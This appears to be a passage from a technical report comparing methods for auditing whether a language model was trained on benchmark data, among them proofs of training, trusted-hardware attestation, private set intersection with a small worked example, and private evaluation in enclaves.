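The largest model in the proofs of training compared here is an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Kaizen, the system tested on it, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) still lists efficient proofs for modern training as an open research problem. Proofs would have to be vastly faster to cover a frontier model. Even at one second per token, proving a run of 15 trillion tokens would take one machine about 475,000 years, and a large language model does far more arithmetic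 on a token than MobileNet does on an image.

*ZKPROV* (2025) avoids this computation by linking a model to approved datasets without proving each training step. It does this through signed descriptions of the data and commitments to the weights. The method is meant for fields such as healthcare, where users want to know that a model trained on a reliable dataset, but a contamination auditor also has to know what else the model trained on.

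Lycklama and colleagues take another approach. Their system, Arc, issues cryptographic receipts that link the training data to the model and its predictions, so a later audit can check that everyone has supplied the original inputs. When several parties train a model jointly under encryption, Arc requires at least one party running the computation to be honest. That assumption is reasonable for a group of banks, but a developer that trains alone has no partner to prevent it from cheating.

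### Hardware that reports what it ran

Trusted hardware is a less demanding way to link a model to its training data. A secure enclave can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran and the data it used. If a developer trained a model entirely inside enclaves, the attestation could include the corpus's root hash. An auditor who searched a corpus with the same root hash would then know it was the right one.

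Allen and colleagues describe this idea for hospitals that pool patient records. The finished model would come with an attestation of who contributed data and how the training worked. Their paper proposes the idea but does not test it on a large model.

The available measurements are for running a model, which is much easier than training one. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without its confidential mode. Confidential mode increased the time per test item by about 1%, from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and Allen and colleagues warn that the overhead can be high for work that moves a lot of data.

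An auditor who relies on an attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection. Allen and colleagues describe a recurring problem with side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. The risk is greater than usual in a contamination audit because the developer under suspicion may own the machines and have long, unsupervised access to them. The attestations must also cover every stage of training from the first random weights onwards, and a developer cannot create them for a model it has already trained.

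Developers could use enclaves sooner for the search itself. An enclave could attest that it ran the auditor's script, unaltered, on files with a particular root. This would settle one of the doubts about letting a developer run the script, but the auditor would still have to trust that those files were the training data.

### A proof that leaves the corpus out

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) presented what they call a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. It lets a developer prove a finished model's loss on a chosen text, but despite the name, it proves nothing about the training data. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tune the model to do well on it.

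Leaving out the training steps makes the proof much faster. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the loss on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. They measured the main operations separately on artificial data, interpolated some of the timings and added up the results. They contrast these estimates with the computation ZKAudit and Kaizen require, but those systems prove a training step, while zkLLMPoT proves only what a finished model does.

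One proposal uses a proof of the model's loss on a text as a "membership check", treating an unusually low loss as a sign that the model memorised the text. This is ordinary membership inference, except that the loss is certified, and it has the same weaknesses.

The proof could still let an auditor run Oren and colleagues' order test on a model whose API gives no token probabilities. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, or about 100 blocks of 512 tokens. Proving the loss for the published order and 99 shuffles would take 10,000 proofs. At 131 seconds each, a single GPU would need about 15 days. An auditor might accept that for one important benchmark, though only for a model far smaller than today's leading ones. The developer also sees the text the auditor chooses, so the auditor should not use questions that must stay secret.

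### Keeping the auditor's questions secret

An auditor who gives a private benchmark's questions to a developer may contaminate the developer's next model. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey estimating that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks by sending them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under terms that did not rule out training on the items.

A developer could release a searchable summary of its corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes Data Portraits, which record training data in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a string is in a set. A search always finds a stored string but occasionally returns a false match. An auditor could download the table and check private questions without sending them to anyone. Publishers could also search it for their own articles, which might discourage a developer from releasing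 it. The auditor would also have no proof that the developer had built the table from the whole corpus.

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. Sending plain hashes is less secure, because a developer can hash its own guesses and look for matches. In one common method, the parties turn each string into a number and disguise it by raising it to secret powers and keeping only the remainder after division by an agreed prime.

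Suppose the prime is 23, the auditor's secret power is 3, the developer's is 5, and both lists contain a string whose number is 4. The auditor calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. The developer raises 18 to the power of 5, gets a remainder of 3 and returns it. The developer also raises its own 4 to the power of 5, gets a remainder of 12 and sends that. The auditor raises 12 to the power of 3 and again gets a remainder of 3, so the strings match. Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither side can work out the other's strings from the numbers it receives. The auditor learns which of its own questions matched, and the developer learns only how many strings the auditor sent.

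This method checks past training, but only for exact matches. The amount of data the developer must send depends on the size of its list. At 32 bytes per disguised string, the developer would send about 480 TB for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. For a set of 100 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, it would send about 3.2 TB, which is manageable.

Private set intersection does not stop a developer from using an incomplete list of its training data. In a master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) tries to solve this by combining a private overlap check with a proof of training. In the thesis's example, a bank suspects that another company trained a model on the bank's stolen customer records, but cannot reveal the records to prove it. The protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language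 models, and takes up to about 3 seconds per training step. It also uses separate commitments to the training data for the training proof and the overlap check, and does not yet prove that both contain the same data, so a cheating trainer might pass the overlap check with different data.

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE for a different purpose, which is to test a model on a private benchmark and reveal only the results. The benchmark's owner can send encrypted questions, and the developer encrypted weights, to an enclave that runs the test. They can instead use secure multi-party computation, in which their computers exchange disguised messages and neither party sees the other's data.

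The enclave is far more practical than multi-party computation, which took 12.3 seconds per item for Llama 2 7B, about 230 times as long as an ordinary test. Multi-party computation also sent about 199,000 gigabytes between the two machines for 5,153 items. The version Rajore and colleagues measured assumes that both sides follow the protocol and know the model's architecture.

TRUCE prevents future leaks but doesn't check whether the model was already trained on the test questions. If the questions were already online, or their author adapted them from public material, the model may have been trained on them before the test began. An auditor could use private set intersection to look for earlier exposure, then test the model through TRUCE to avoid further leaks.

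### What would work at frontier scale today?

| Method | Largest model tested | Usable at frontier scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash tree of the corpus | Size of model does not matter | Yes |
| Private set intersection | Size of model does not matter | Yes for smaller datasets, costly for pretraining data |
| Checks on training records | 1 billion parameters | Perhaps, but not for reinforcement learning or small additions |
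| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 10 million parameters | No |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters (estimated) | Not yet |
| Trusted hardware | 7 billion parameters (running the model only) | Probably for searches and private tests, unproven for training |

Commitments are the easiest first step. At 1 gigabyte per second, one machine could hash 60 TB of training text in about 17 hours. The developer could publish a separate root for each training stage before that stage began. A hash tree of whole documents would be enough if auditors could later inspect the files. The developer could build the much larger tree of strings only if remote auditors needed it.

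Checks on training records are the most promising way to link the data to the model, because the compute they need grows roughly in line with the compute used for training. Choi and colleagues found that the memorisation effect became clearer as models grew, though it seemed weaker near the end of training. Nobody has shown that the effect holds at frontier scale. A developer would need to plan for the audit before training, because it would have to fix the order of its data, save the random seeds and keep the checkpoints.

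None of these methods can currently prove that a frontier developer did not add one small benchmark file to its training data. But a published root would make hiding such a file riskier. If an employee or a lawsuit later revealed a training file that was missing from the tree, the developer could not claim to have disclosed it all along. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it, and a permanent public record gives it less reason to expect that.
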